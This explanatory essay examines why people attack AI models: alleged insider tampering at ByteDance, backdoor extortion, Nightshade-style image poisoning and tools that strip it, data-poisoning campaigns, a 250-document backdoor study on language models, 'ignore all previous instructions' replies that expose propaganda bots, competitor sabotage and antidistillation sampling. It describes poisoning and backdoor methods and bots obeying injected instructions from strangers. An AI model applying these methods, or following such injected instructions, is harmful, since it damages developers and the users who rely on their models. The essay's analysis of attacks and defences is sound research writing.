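Some attackers want to damage a model, or at least threaten to, unlike a seller who biases a shop's recommendations and loses out if shoppers stop trusting them. Someone seeking revenge wants to hurt the model's owner. An extortionist threatens damage to get the owner to pay, and would rather not carry out the threat. A protester uses the damage to send a message or put pressure on the owner. Someone protecting their own work or image wants developers to avoid using it for fear of harming their models.

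Attackers with any of these motives could use the same technique. Suppose the expelled seller poisons the shop's training data. If he tells nobody and enjoys the damage, his motive is revenge. If he emails the shop and offers to stop for $5,000, it's extortion, and if he announces that he will stop once the shop pays its sellers on time, it's protest. If he poisons only his own product photos because the shop keeps training on them without asking, it's self-protection.

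| Motive | What would make the attacker stop | What the owner has to know |
|---|---|---|
| Revenge | Enough damage to satisfy him | Nothing, though he may want the owner to know who did it |
| Extortion | Payment | The threat, and how to pay |
| Protest | A change in what the owner does | What the protest is about |
| Self-protection | The owner leaving his work or image alone | That some of the material is harmful, but not which |

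Attackers who want to extort or protest usually announce their attacks, because the attacks fail if nobody hears about them. Someone seeking revenge can succeed without telling anyone, which makes revenge attacks harder to document.

### An intern's alleged grievance at ByteDance

A widely reported case of alleged revenge involves an intern at ByteDance, the Chinese company that owns TikTok. According to TechNode, ByteDance claims that he tampered with the code of a model training project in June and July 2024 because he was unhappy with how the company allocated resources. ByteDance dismissed him in August. In November, Chinese media reported that it was suing him in a Beijing court for 8 million yuan (about $1.1 million) in damages, 20,000 yuan in expenses and a public apology.

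The intern has repeatedly denied the accusation. A company insider told Yicai that he blamed another intern and reported the alleged defamation to the police. No ruling seems to have been widely reported, so the account of what he did and why still comes mostly from the company that is suing him.

Posts on Chinese social media in October 2024 put ByteDance's loss from the tampering at up to $10 million. *The company that owns TikTok just fired an intern who 'maliciously interfered'* (Rogelberg, 2024) repeats that figure in its headline as though it were established. According to The Star's *ByteDance seeks US$1.1mil damages from intern in AI breach case, report says*, ByteDance called the rumours of losses in the millions of dollars and of more than 8,000 affected processors "seriously exaggerated". It also said that the tampering had not affected its commercial projects or its large models.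 ByteDance had a reason to play down the loss to reassure customers, but it also had a reason to claim the full loss when it sued, and it claimed only about a ninth of the rumoured $10 million. TechNode reports that legal experts suggested the amount claimed matched direct losses such as wasted computing power.

The alleged attack needed an insider's access. An outsider has to get bad examples into the training data and hope that they survive filtering, whereas someone who can edit the training code can make a run fail directly. Revenge for being dismissed cannot have been the motive, because ByteDance dismissed the intern after the alleged tampering.

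The reported grievance doesn't establish that the motive was revenge. Yicai attributes the complaint about resources to a ByteDance notice of 5 November and cites the head of a Chinese AI institution, who said the dispute also concerned technical direction, but adds that ByteDance hasn't confirmed the exact cause. Training needs scarce processors, and a person who ruins a colleague's training run might hope to get them sooner. The damage would then be a means of getting ahead, as it is for a company that sabotages a competitor. If the allegations are true, the motive depends on whether he would have stopped once he got the processors he wanted, which the reports don't establish.

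In December 2024 NeurIPS, a major machine-learning conference, gave an award to a paper on image generation whose first author was the intern. ByteDance's commercial technology department produced the paper with Peking University. This kind of research uses a lot of computing power, so the award makes a dispute over resources more believable. The award isn't evidence that he sabotaged anything, because many researchers want more processors than they get.

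### Extortion

An extortionist asks for money in return for damage he doesn't do. The reports on ByteDance mention no such demand, and neither do those on the poisoning campaigns of 2026, so the example here is invented. Someone emails the shop, claims to have planted a backdoor in the model behind its chat assistant, and wants $20,000 to keep the trigger secret. If the shop cares only about money, it should pay a demand *D* only if

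$$D < (p - q)\,L$$

where *L* is the loss if the trigger gets out, *p* is the chance that it gets out if the shop refuses, and *q* is the chance that it gets out even if the shop pays. If the loss would be $100,000, *p* is 0.5 and *q* is 0.4, then paying is worth at most $10,000 and the shop should refuse.

The extortionist wants the shop to think that *p* is high and *q* is low. He can raise *p* by revealing a trigger and letting the shop watch its assistant produce gibberish, but the shop can then block that phrase, so he needs a second trigger to threaten with. Lowering *q* is harder. A criminal who has encrypted a company's files can hand over a key that the company can test, but someone who has planted a backdoor in another company's model can't remove it and can only promise to keep quiet.

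A threat to poison future training is weaker still. The attacker can't demonstrate the damage in advance, it might take months to appear, and an owner who keeps old copies of the weights can restore one. Backups reduce *L*, which lowers the most that any extortionist can get, but they don't deter someone who wants revenge and would be satisfied with a week of disruption.

Some demands for money only resemble extortion. A researcher may tell the shop about a flaw, ask for a reward and publish after 90 days whether or not the shop pays. This isn't extortion, because the shop can't buy her silence, but it would be if she offered to keep quiet for a fee. A protester who threatens to poison the model unless the shop stops training on private messages also uses a threat to get what he wants, but the shop's customers benefit.

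### How Glaze and Nightshade work

Artists have the best-known tools for self-protection. Text-to-image models learn from hundreds of millions of captioned pictures, mostly from the web, and a developer can ignore a website owner's request not to collect them. Glaze and Nightshade, both from the University of Chicago, let artists alter their pictures before publishing them so that the pictures mislead a model trained on them.

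These tools depend on a difference between what people and models notice. A model converts a picture into a list of numbers called features, and two pictures that look the same to a person can have quite different features. The software therefore searches for a small change *δ* to a picture *x* that moves its features towards those of some other picture, *a*. In outline:

$$\min_{\delta} \; D\big(F(x+\delta),\, F(a)\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad |\delta| < \varepsilon$$

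Here *F* computes the features, *D* measures how far apart two sets of features are, and *ε* keeps the change too small for people to notice. Glaze uses a picture in a different style for *a*, so that a model processes a charcoal portrait as, for example, an abstract painting. Nightshade uses a picture of a different thing, such as a cat when the artist's picture shows a dog. The artist publishes the altered picture, which still looks like a dog and is captioned as one, and the model learns that dogs have the features of cats.

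*Nightshade* (Shan, Ding and colleagues, 2023) explains that Glaze and Nightshade defend against different people. Glaze is meant to stop someone at home from training his own copy of a model on 10 or 20 pictures by one artist to imitate her. It assumes that she has protected most of those pictures, and it harms only the would-be imitator. Nightshade targets the base model that the developer releases, so the damage reaches everyone who uses that model, which may include thousands of people who have never heard of the artist.

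Nightshade showed that image models can be poisoned, although researchers had generally thought that training on so many pictures made them too big for that. Shan and colleagues point out that a model is trained on far fewer pictures of any one thing. They examined a popular training set of about 600 million captioned pictures and found that over 92% of its concepts each appeared with less than 0.04% of the pictures. An attacker who wants to corrupt only how the model draws dragons can therefore ignore nearly all the other pictures.

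Even so, 0.04% of 600 million is 240,000 pictures, and Nightshade can work with fewer than 100. Poisoned pictures can work even when they are outnumbered because they are more consistent. Ordinary pictures of a dragon differ in their captions, composition and features, and Shan and colleagues argue that these differences partly cancel out in training. They design the poisoned pictures to push the model in a single direction. Developers also often update an existing model on newly collected pictures instead of starting again, and a small update would include fewer ordinary pictures to offset the poisoned ones.

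Shan and colleagues first tried plain mislabelling, such as captioning pictures of cats as dogs. It took 500 to 1,000 pictures to corrupt a concept, and a developer could easily spot them. With Nightshade, 50 pictures were highly likely to make Stable Diffusion XL, then the newest version of a widely used image model, draw a cow when someone asked for a car. The damage also spread to related ideas. Poisoning "fantasy art" affected the model's pictures of dragons and its response to the name of the fantasy painter Michael Whelan. After 250 separate attacks on different concepts, the model could no longer produce meaningful pictures of anything. If each attack took 50 to 100 pictures, the total would be 12,500 to 25,000.

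These are laboratory results, so the researchers could be certain that the poison reached the training data. But artists can't easily find out what happened to a picture after a crawler collected it.

### What the damage is supposed to achieve

Shan and colleagues propose Nightshade as a "strong disincentive" to training without permission. They suggest it for individual artists, film studios, publishers and game producers, who otherwise depend on requests that developers can ignore. If the purpose is to deter, Nightshade succeeds when developers avoid training on their pictures without permission, even if it never damages a model.

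A developer that cares only about cost will pay for licensed pictures instead of collecting them for free if

$$\ell < \min(s\,h,\; k)$$

where *ℓ* is the price of a licence for one picture, *s* is the share of free pictures that are poisoned, *h* is the loss that each poisoned picture causes, and *k* is the cost of cleaning a picture. Suppose that one free picture in 1,000 is poisoned and that each causes $50 of damage. A free picture then costs five cents on average, and a licence at three cents is a bargain. But if the developer can clean any picture for a tenth of a cent, it will do that instead. However potent the poison is, it can't push the cost of free pictures above the cost of cleaning them.

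Cleaning protected pictures has become easier. *Interpreting Structured Perturbations in Image Protection Methods for Diffusion Models* (2025) describes LightShed, a tool that Foerster and colleagues published the same year. The patterns that protection tools add are more regular than the pictures underneath, so LightShed trains a network to ignore what a picture shows and reconstruct only the added pattern. If the amount of information in the reconstruction passes a threshold, LightShed flags the picture as protected and subtracts the pattern. This worked well on Glaze and on patterns like Nightshade's, even when a picture had several protections.

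A developer may not need a special tool to remove protection from images. Pleimling, Abdullah and colleagues (2026), in *Off-The-Shelf Image-to-Image Models Are All You Need*, gave protected pictures to ordinary image models and asked them to remove the noise. In eight case studies, this defeated six kinds of protection, and it removed Mist, a tool similar to Glaze, more effectively than LightShed did. More capable models were better at it, so the problem will probably get worse for artists. The researchers also tried to build protections that could withstand their method, and failed. Their case studies cover style imitation, face manipulation and watermarks, so they are only indirect evidence about Nightshade.

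By a rough calculation, cleaning seems affordable. Shan and colleagues cite a cost of about $600,000 for the 150,000 hours of processor time that went into the first version of Stable Diffusion, or $4 an hour. Assuming cleaning takes one second per picture, it would cost about a tenth of a cent each, or $670,000 for 600 million pictures. This would have roughly doubled the bill for Stable Diffusion, but it would probably still be cheaper than licensing the pictures, since few artists would sell a licence for a tenth of a cent. A tool like LightShed could cut the cost further by picking out the pictures that need cleaning.

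Timing also puts artists at a disadvantage. Pleimling and colleagues point out that a person has only one chance to protect a picture. Once it is online, anyone can save a copy and wait for a better cleaning tool. Deterrence could still work for a while if developers want new pictures immediately or don't trust the cleaned versions.

Monash University and the Australian Federal Police made a similar tool, Silverer, which lets people alter their own photos to stop others from using them for deepfakes. Thomson, a lecturer in visual communication, compares data poisoning to the jagged make-up that artists devised to defeat facial recognition. The make-up has the same protective motive, but it is evasion rather than poisoning because it leaves the trained model unchanged.

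### Campaigns to poison training data

Website operators have a more practical complaint, which is that crawlers collecting training data sometimes send so many requests that the effect resembles a deliberate attempt to knock the site offline. *Poisoning scraperbots with iocaine* (Alden, 2026) describes iocaine, a free program that serves these crawlers nonsense to make the collected text less useful, in the hope that collecting it will stop being worth the money. An operator who uses iocaine for this reason succeeds if the crawlers go away.

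Poison Fountain, which appeared in January 2026, also feeds bad data to crawlers, but its organisers want the crawlers to take it. The project gives website owners links to poisoned data that they can hide in their pages. The organisers say on their website that they agree with the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton that "machine intelligence is a threat to the human species", and that "we want to inflict damage on machine intelligence systems". Landymore (2026) quotes both statements in *Engineers Deploy “Poison Fountain” That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems*. He also reports that an anonymous member of the project told *The Register* that the data consists of code with logic errors and other bugs, and that the members work for major American AI companies.

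Poison Fountain's stated motive differs from the self-protection of artists who use Nightshade. If every developer paid for its training data, Nightshade's users would have little reason to continue, but Poison Fountain's stated reason would still apply. Its organisers say they want to weaken the technology itself, not just draw attention to their view of it, which makes the campaign closer to sabotage than to ordinary protest.

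The founder of r/PoisonAI, a Reddit forum that also started in January 2026, had a simpler reason, telling Exame that the forum exists only because "I hate generative AI" (*Ele criou um fórum no Reddit para sabotar o negócio bilionário*, 2026). Hatred is close to revenge, but the founder didn't mention being wronged. The members may well have other reasons, and much of what they post is comedy. One post is an obituary for "Dr. Poi Sonai", a much-loved expert on language models who supposedly invented the seahorse emoji, which doesn't exist. Google's AI answer correctly called him fictional, but added details about the meme that had no basis outside the forum's joke.

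The forum's best-known success came in June, when DuckDuckGo's search assistant falsely told people that Donald Trump had died of rabies. AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026) reports that the answer seems to have been corrected. According to Exame, the security specialist Teddy Ferdinand told readers not to mistake this for a fault in the model. The assistant had searched the web, found the forum's posts and a fake news site, and summarised them. The forum had poisoned the search results, not anyone's training data. Such damage is much easier to undo, because the assistant can give a correct answer as soon as it finds better pages.

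A seller who plants praise for his kettle uses much the same method. Robbie Ford, a media researcher at Monash University, told AdNews that whether people call it poisoning or a brand campaign depends on their perspective. Reddit said it had taken no action against the forum because the posts were clearly satire. That is a judgement about how people read the posts, and the search assistant had treated them as serious.

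Exame reported that the forum had 34,000 users, and a few days later AdNews reported 46,000 followers. Neither figure shows how many people post, let alone how many would make any effort to damage a model.

### What 250 documents can and can't do

Campaigns like these would matter more if a small amount of bad text could ruin a large model. Three Monash researchers write in a Conversation article, republished by Stuff (2026), that only 250 poisoned documents could compromise the outputs of models of any size. The figure comes from *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (October 2025), in which Alexandra Souly and colleagues planted backdoors that made models write gibberish. Their largest model had 13 billion parameters, so the experiment doesn't show that the figure holds for models of any size, and a backdoor does much narrower damage than ruining a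 model.

Souly and colleagues found that 100 poisoned documents were too few to create a backdoor. With 250 the backdoor worked, but the models still wrote normally unless they saw the trigger. The study assumed the attacker wanted to go unnoticed, so a general decline in the model's writing would have counted as a failure. Someone who wanted to ruin the model would gain almost nothing from this attack, because hardly anyone would ever type the trigger.

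The number is probably so small because the trigger is rare. If ordinary text never contains it, the poisoned documents are the model's only evidence of what comes next. An attacker who wanted to damage the model's ordinary English or programming would have to counteract all the good examples it learns from. The 250 documents came to about 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016% of the largest model's training data. To make up even 1% of that data, an attacker would need about 1.5 million documents of the same length, and 1% might not be enough to do noticeable harm.

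Nightshade provides better evidence that poison can cause general damage, since 250 attacks on separate concepts ruined an image model altogether. (The match with the 250 documents is a coincidence, as each attack used dozens of pictures.) But Shan and colleagues had to build up that damage one concept at a time with carefully optimised pictures, and campaigns to poison language models have published nothing comparable.

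Souly and colleagues also found that further training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German. They didn't test whether their backdoors would survive the full process that turns a raw model into an assistant, and they say they have not demonstrated a complete attack. Poison Fountain has another weakness, which is that developers can run code and discard whatever doesn't work. Subtle bugs might go undetected, and Landymore thinks it is unclear how easily companies can filter the data out.

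A narrow backdoor would suit some of the other motives better. A protester could publish the trigger to show everyone a famous chatbot talking nonsense, which would embarrass its owner without misleading anybody. An extortionist could use the backdoor to prove that his threat was real.

### Exposing propaganda bots

Some people attack a model because of what its operator is doing with it. *Ignore All Previous Instructions* (Day, Jezierska and Woodgate, 2026) discusses social media users who suspect that an account spreading propaganda is a language model. They reply to the account, tell it to disregard its instructions, and ask for something absurd, such as a cupcake recipe. If the account posts a recipe, everyone reading the thread can see that it is a bot.

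Day and colleagues call this jailbreaking, but it's closer to prompt injection, because developers don't train models to refuse cupcake recipes. The trick works because the bot follows a stranger's reply as if it came from the person running the account. That person counts as the owner here, and the attack harms him to warn other readers. It doesn't stop the bot from posting, so it works only if people notice.

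Day and colleagues present the practice as a nonviolent way to calm political conflict, because hostile posts provoke people less once they know a machine wrote them. They offer no data on whether it works. Their one example, which they describe as unverified, is a widely shared screenshot of an apparently pro-Russian account supplying a recipe. They also acknowledge that a bot that resists the trick may look more human afterwards.

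A recipe is weaker proof that an account is a bot than it looks, because a real person might find the request funny and post one. His political opponents could then dismiss everything he had written as the work of a bot. People who make this request see little risk in a false accusation because they assume a real person would just be confused.

### Does taking work without consent justify poisoning?

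The moral case for poisoning usually begins with consent. Its steps are roughly these:

1. Developers train models on people's work without their consent, and this wrongs them.
2. People may resist a wrong themselves when the ordinary remedies fail.
3. Poisoning resists this wrong at an acceptable cost to everyone else.
4. So people whose work developers take without consent may poison it.

Many developers would reject the first premise. They can say that a model learns from public pictures as human artists do, and nobody asks permission to look at a painting. The comparison is weak in one respect, because no human artist can produce thousands of imitations a day and undercut the person who painted the original. Thomson calls poisoning an answer to an intrusion on the "fundamental moral rights of artists and users", but this assumes the first premise without supporting it. The premise is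 plausible for an illustrator whose style people can now copy for pennies, but much less so for someone whose only connection to the data is a few forum posts.

The evidence for the second premise is mixed. Opt-out requests depend on the developer's goodwill, as Shan and colleagues complain. Lawsuits sometimes work, and a group of authors won a settlement from Anthropic. But that case was about how the company had obtained their books, and an illustrator who sues on her own could wait years and win nothing.

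The Monash researchers defend poisoning as a possible form of civil disobedience, and quote the philosopher John Rawls, who thought such disobedience could help stabilise a constitutional system. But for Rawls, civil disobedience was a public act that appealed to the majority's sense of justice, usually to change a law or policy. Nightshade works only if the developer can't tell which pictures are poisoned. Its makers announced the tool publicly, and an artist can say openly that she uses it, so it isn't entirely secret. Still, using it is more like what hotel workers did when they put salt in the sugar bowls during labour disputes than what Rosa Parks did, to take two of the researchers' own examples.

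In that example, the guests were the ones who tasted the salt. The third premise faces the same difficulty, as the Monash researchers themselves point out. People trust AI systems too much, so a model that gives worse answers may mislead them instead of putting them off. The headline of TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* warns of a "huge risk of collateral damage". The developer is partly responsible because it chose to take the data and sell the result, but that doesn't excuse a poisoner who could see the harm coming.

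A better answer is that some damage does users little harm. If an image model draws a cow when somebody asks for a car, the user sees the mistake immediately and loses a few seconds. Bugs in generated code are harder to notice, and they can end up in software used by people who have never used a chatbot. This answer is therefore a much stronger defense of Nightshade than of Poison Fountain.

Small developers could also suffer more than large ones. A big company can pay for licences or for data cleaning, while a university group may have to use a public dataset as it is. If poisoning mainly hurt such groups, it would strengthen the companies that most artists are angry about. Being small doesn't entitle a developer to anyone's work, and training only on pictures used with permission would be safer. But even a developer that respects every opt-out notice could pick up a poisoned copy that someone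 has reposted on a site without a notice.

An artist could largely prevent this by marking her pictures as poisoned with a machine-readable label that stays with the file. She would lose little if a developer skipped the labelled pictures, because that is what she wants. But a less scrupulous developer could use the labels to find which pictures to clean, so she would give up some protection to spare the careful developers. A label would not suit anyone who wants to damage models, because it would help developers avoid the poisoned pictures.

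The third premise also depends on whether poisoning achieves anything. In *AI poisoning*, Wilkowski (2026) accepts that people can often manipulate models successfully, but finds it hard to regard such methods as resistance to the exploitation of creative work. If developers can easily remove the poison, it no longer deters the large ones, and no benefit offsets any harm to users or small developers. Most of this objection doesn't apply to Glaze because, even when it fails, it hurts nobody except a person trying to copy the artist's style.

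Poison Fountain's organisers cite a danger to humanity, so the argument from consent doesn't apply to them. That danger, if real, could justify more harm to users than a copyright grievance could, but the organisers would also have to show that their poison reduces it. A model that has learned to write faulty code is less useful, but it could also be more dangerous if people keep relying on it.

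## Degrading a competitor's model to gain an advantage

Competitor sabotage means making a competitor's model work worse to gain an advantage over its owner. When a shop attacks a rival's model, for example, the attack succeeds only if the rival's disappointed customers switch to the attacker's shop.

A rival that breaks a shop's recommendation model still sells the same kettles with the same model of its own, and looks better only by comparison. A company that copies a competitor's model, by contrast, gets a better product. Sabotage also differs from demoting another seller's kettle, because that seller needs the shop's model to keep working.

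### Raising a rival's costs

Economists have long studied how a company can profit by making a competitor worse off, though mostly through tactics other than sabotage. *Raising Rivals' Costs* (Salop and Scheffman, 1983) starts with predatory pricing, in which a large company sells cheaply until its competitors give up. The large company loses money faster than its competitors because it sells more, and the profits that are supposed to follow may never come.

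Raising competitors' costs avoids these problems. For example, a company might lobby for a product standard that it already meets but its competitors don't, or persuade suppliers not to deal with them. A competitor with higher costs sells less, so the company can immediately raise its price or take a larger share of the market, and it profits even if the competitor stays in business.

Salop and Scheffman consider a dominant company surrounded by many small ones. If the dominant company keeps its output the same, raising the others' costs pays when

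$$\Delta p > \Delta AC$$

where Δ*p* is the rise in the price it can charge for that output and Δ*AC* is the rise in its own average cost. Suppose that an attack on their recommendation models forces small shops to pick recommendations by hand, which adds $3 to the cost of each order. The dominant shop might then be able to charge $2 more without losing sales. If the attack costs it 50 cents per order, it gains $1.50 on each one. The result depends on the shoppers. If they would simply stop buying kettles when prices rose, the dominant shop couldn't charge more and would have paid for the attack in vain.

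The argument doesn't fully apply to attacks on models. One advantage Salop and Scheffman identify is that a company can often make such tactics irreversible, but an owner with backups can restore a damaged model. A saboteur also has to worry about getting caught, unlike a company that lobbies openly for a product standard.

### Sabotage in contests

In 1989, the economist Edward Lazear analysed a similar problem inside companies. Employees competing for a promotion can improve their chances by doing better work or by sabotaging a colleague's. A bigger pay gap between the winner and the loser encourages both.

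Developers sometimes compete in the same way. Suppose two of them want a hospital contract worth $50 million in profit, which will go to whichever model scores higher in a trial. Each point of difference between the scores changes a developer's chance of winning by five percentage points, so a point is worth $2.5 million to a developer whether it raises its own score or lowers its competitor's. If improving its own model by a point costs $2 million and sabotage costs $600,000 a point, including the expected cost of punishment, sabotage is more profitable.

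The hospital could remove the temptation by splitting the contract so that the winner makes $30 million and the loser $20 million. The gap would then be $10 million and a point would be worth only $500,000, which is less than sabotage costs. But an honest improvement also costs more than that, so the hospital would probably get worse models.

In the repeated laboratory contests in *Sabotage in Tournaments*, participants worked harder and sabotaged each other more when the gap between the prizes was larger. They sabotaged less when the experimenters called it "sabotage". According to the paper, reliable data on sabotage in real organisations is almost nonexistent, so it is unclear how far these results apply to companies, where the stakes and penalties are much higher.

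### When sabotage pays

A simple model shows when a company would profit from sabotaging a competitor. It should attack, if it cares only about money, when

$$sL - c - pF > 0$$

Here *L* is the profit on the business that the target loses, *s* is the attacker's share of that business, *c* is the cost of the attack, *p* is the chance of getting caught and *F* is the penalty. Suppose that *L* is $100 million, *c* is $1 million, *p* is 0.1 and *F* is $150 million. The attack then costs $16 million on average, counting the expected penalty of $15 million. Whether that is worth paying depends on how many competitors share the target's customers:

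| Competitors sharing the business equally | Attacker's share | Attacker's average gain | Gain to each of the others |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $100 million | $84 million | – |
| 5 | $20 million | $4 million | $20 million |
| 6 | $16.7 million | $0.7 million | $16.7 million |
| 7 | $14.3 million | –$1.7 million | $14.3 million |
| 10 | $10 million | –$6 million | $10 million |

This is a free-rider problem, in which people can benefit from something somebody else paid for. With five competitors, the attacker gains $4 million, while each of the other four gains $20 million without doing anything, so all five would prefer that someone else attack. With ten, nobody attacks, although the group would gain $84 million in total if one did.

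The ten could attack together. If they split the costs and a single penalty, each would pay $1.6 million on average and gain $10 million. But each extra conspirator makes it more likely that someone will talk. A court might also fine each of them the full $150 million, which would make the expected penalty alone $15 million each, even if the chance of getting caught stayed the same.

Small changes to the assumptions can also make the attack unprofitable for one of five competitors. If a quarter of the lost customers give up on chat assistants, the attacker's share falls to $15 million and it loses $1 million. If the target restores a backup and loses only half as much business, the attacker loses $6 million. The calculation also leaves out retaliation, which could cost the attacker more than a fine if the target found out who was responsible.

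Sabotage is therefore most tempting in a market with two companies, where the attacker gains nearly all the customers the target loses. It makes less sense in a crowded market, unless customers who leave the target tend to switch to the attacker.

### When copying pays better

A company that copies a competitor's model doesn't have to share the benefit. If the copy earns a profit of *V*, costs $3 million to make, and has an 80% chance of leading to a $5 million penalty, the copier gains *V* minus $7 million on average. Copying is better than sabotage in the market with five competitors, where sabotage gains $4 million, if *V* is more than $11 million. In the market with ten, sabotage loses money, and copying is profitable if *V* is more than $7 million.

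These numbers are based on the assumption that a copier is likely to get caught but unlikely to suffer much for it. This is consistent with the response to the distillation allegations of 2026, since the United States had not added any company to the Entity List over them by mid-October.

For companies with little to gain from copying a competitor's model, sabotage could be more attractive. A developer whose model is already as good as the target's would learn almost nothing from a copy, and a developer that has to win a contract next week doesn't have time to train on the target's answers.

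### Competitors who train a model together

Companies sometimes train a model jointly because none of them has enough data alone. In federated learning, each company keeps its data private, works out how the shared model should change to fit that data, and sends only this update to a central server. The server averages the updates and sends the improved model back. A participating company can damage its competitors' models without breaking into their systems, because it is already allowed to contribute to the model they share.

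Dorner, Pashaliev and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing Honesty among Competitors in Collaborative Learning and Optimization*, examine what happens when the participants also compete for customers. They assume that each company wants its own model to be accurate and the others' to be inaccurate. In the simplest version, each of *N* companies is trying to estimate an average, and company *i* receives

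$$R_i = \frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{j \ne i} e_j \; - \; \lambda_i e_i$$

where *e* is the squared error of a company's final estimate and *λ* measures how much the company values its own accuracy compared with its competitors' errors.

Suppose three shops want to know how much the average shopper will spend on a kettle. Their own estimates are $40, $42 and $44, and the true answer is $42. If all three report honestly, the server's average is correct. But the third shop reports $74, which raises the average to $52. It knows its extra $30 raised the average by $10, so it subtracts $10 and gets the right answer. The other two use $52 and overprice their kettles.

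The other shops can't solve the problem by relying more on their own data. Dorner and colleagues show that as long as a company gives the shared result any weight, its competitors gain by distorting their reports even more. Nothing limits the distortion, so the collaboration becomes worthless to everyone.

Dorner and colleagues propose a payment to make companies report honestly again. Each company pays a constant *C* times the squared difference between its report and the average report, and the server divides that payment among the others. In the kettle example, the dishonest shop's report is $22 from the average, so if *C* is 0.5, it pays 0.5 × 22², or 242. It gets back 61 from the other two shops' payments, so its net payment is 181. The lie made each competitor's squared error 100, which is worth 100 to the dishonest shop under the formula for *R*, so lying costs it more than it gains.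 If it had honestly reported $44, its net payment would have been only 1.

In this version of the problem, honesty is stable if

$$C > \frac{1}{(N-1)^2 - 1}$$

*C* must exceed 1/3 with three companies, but only 1/80 with ten. One company among ten has little influence on the average, so a small payment outweighs what it could gain by lying. If everyone is honest, each company can expect its payments and receipts to cancel out, although a company with unusual customers may have to pay in a particular round.

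The payments require companies to value money and their competitors' errors on a common scale. Dorner and colleagues also describe a version without money, in which the server adds noise to the results it sends to any company whose report looks suspicious. In a later correction, they report a gap they found while using a language model to try to translate their proofs into a form a computer could check. A company that ignores the shared result completely doesn't care how noisy it is, so it can send unlimited nonsense without harming itself. They now assume that every company relies on the shared result at least slightly, which rules out a company that joins only to do damage.

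The researchers tested the payments on two more realistic tasks, recognising handwriting and judging the sentiment of tweets. They treated each writer as a company and had a third of the writers add random noise to their updates. On the handwriting task, a high level of noise raised the final model's loss, a measure of its error, by 0.042. With large enough payments, the writers did best by adding almost no noise. When everyone was honest, 90% of the writers paid less than 0.006 on average, in the same units as the loss.

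These experiments show that payments can make honesty the better choice, but not that companies cheat without them, because the researchers added the noise themselves. Noise can also be innocent. Dorner and colleagues note that moderate noise has the same effect as leaving out a random part of the data, and that people also add noise to protect privacy. A shop that sent noisy updates might be trying to mislead its competitors, keep a trade secret or protect its customers. The payment discourages all three, but it might not discourage someone seeking revenge, who might consider the damage worth the money.

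### Known cases

Most public evidence of companies attacking competitors' models involves copying. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) reports frequent attempts by private companies and researchers around the world to extract the capabilities of Google's models. One campaign used more than 100,000 prompts, apparently to reproduce Gemini's reasoning in languages other than English. Google describes these companies as trying to clone Gemini rather than make it worse.

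Other cases come closer to competitive sabotage, but none is a confirmed example. The ByteDance intern allegedly tampered with his own company's model, not a competitor's. Poison Fountain's members reportedly work for major AI companies, but the project opposes machine intelligence in general. Some people in the booter survey wanted to affect a business competitor, but the tools they rented flood computers with traffic rather than attack models.

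None of these is a confirmed case of one company degrading another's model. That is only weak evidence that it doesn't happen, because sabotage is harder to notice than copying. Copying a model leaves thousands of queries in the owner's logs, whereas a sabotaged training run can look like an ordinary engineering problem. A company that discovered sabotage might also keep quiet to avoid worrying its customers.

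There are also reasons to expect this kind of sabotage to be rare. A saboteur in a crowded market has to share the benefit with other competitors, and it is difficult to poison a large model in a way that customers would notice. Nearly all customers would miss a backdoor like the ones Souly and colleagues planted.

### Spoiling answers that a competitor copies

Companies have said more about a different way to degrade a competitor's model. An owner that suspects a competitor of copying its model can spoil that model's answers so that a model trained on them performs badly. In September 2026 the NSA, CISA and FBI recommended that American developers do something similar.

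Savani, Trockman and colleagues (2025), in *Antidistillation Sampling*, describe one way to do it. The owner doesn't know what model the copier will train, so it uses a small model of its own, called a proxy, as a stand-in. It makes a second version of the proxy whose weights have moved slightly in the direction that makes it worse at a task such as maths. Then, each time the owner's model is about to choose a token, it compares how likely the two versions are to produce each option. If the worse version prefers a token more than the original does, training on that token would probably push a copier's model in the same harmful direction. The owner's model therefore chooses each token according to a score of roughly this form:

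$$\text{score}(x) = \frac{\log p_T(x)}{\tau} + \lambda\,\hat{\Delta}(x)$$

The first part is how likely the owner's model already was to choose token *x*, adjusted by a setting *τ* that controls randomness. The second part is the estimated harm to the copier, and *λ* sets how much weight the owner gives that harm. Suppose *τ* is 1 and the first part is –1.0 for one token and –1.2 for another, so the model is slightly more likely to choose the first token. If their estimated harms are –0.5 and 0.5 and *λ* is 0.4, the scores become –1.2 and –1.0, and the second token becomes more likely. Both tokens were plausible, so a customer might not notice the difference.

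Savani and colleagues tested this on maths problems, using three different models as the teacher, the proxy and the copier's student. The teacher could still get 70% of the answers right while training on its reasoning left the student less accurate than before. Making the teacher's output more random reduced the student's accuracy as much only when the teacher's own accuracy fell to 20%. The method worked even though the student had a different design from the proxy.

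Ordinary customers may still get a worse product. *Conflict-Aware Logit Adapters for Utility-Preserving Anti-Distillation* (2026) reports that the method sometimes made a model switch languages partway through its reasoning, even though the question was in English and the final answer was correct. The damage to a copier's model may also be temporary. In *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning*, Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026) found that further training largely removed the effect of mildly spoiled answers in small models, although even mild spoiling made the teacher noticeably worse.

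At least one large developer, Google, says it uses defences of this kind. Its Threat Intelligence Group mentions real-time measures that "can degrade student model performance", but doesn't explain how they work or how much damage they do. The phrase could cover withholding useful information as well as deliberately spoiling it.

The evidence about Anthropic is less conclusive. Axios' *Anthropic leaked 500,000 lines of its own source code* (2026) reports that the company accidentally published the source code of its programming tool Claude Code in March 2026. The developer alex000kim (2026) found a setting in the code that adds descriptions of fake tools to the model's instructions. Anyone who recorded the tool's traffic to train a competing model would also record the fakes. The security company Trend Micro describes the same setting. The code shows that Anthropic built this defence, but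 not whether the company ever switched it on for customers.

#### Is this sabotage?

*Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026) treats these defences as a generalisation of data poisoning. That seems technically right, because the owner deliberately supplies training data that makes another developer's model worse. This counts as an attack under the broad definition, since the other developer doesn't want it to happen.

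The owner's motive could be self-protection, as it is for an artist who uses Nightshade. The damage reaches only a developer that trains on the answers, and the developer can avoid it by not copying. The owner may only want the copying to stop, but when the copier is a competitor, the owner also gains if the copy is bad, so the owner's actions alone don't show which result it wanted.

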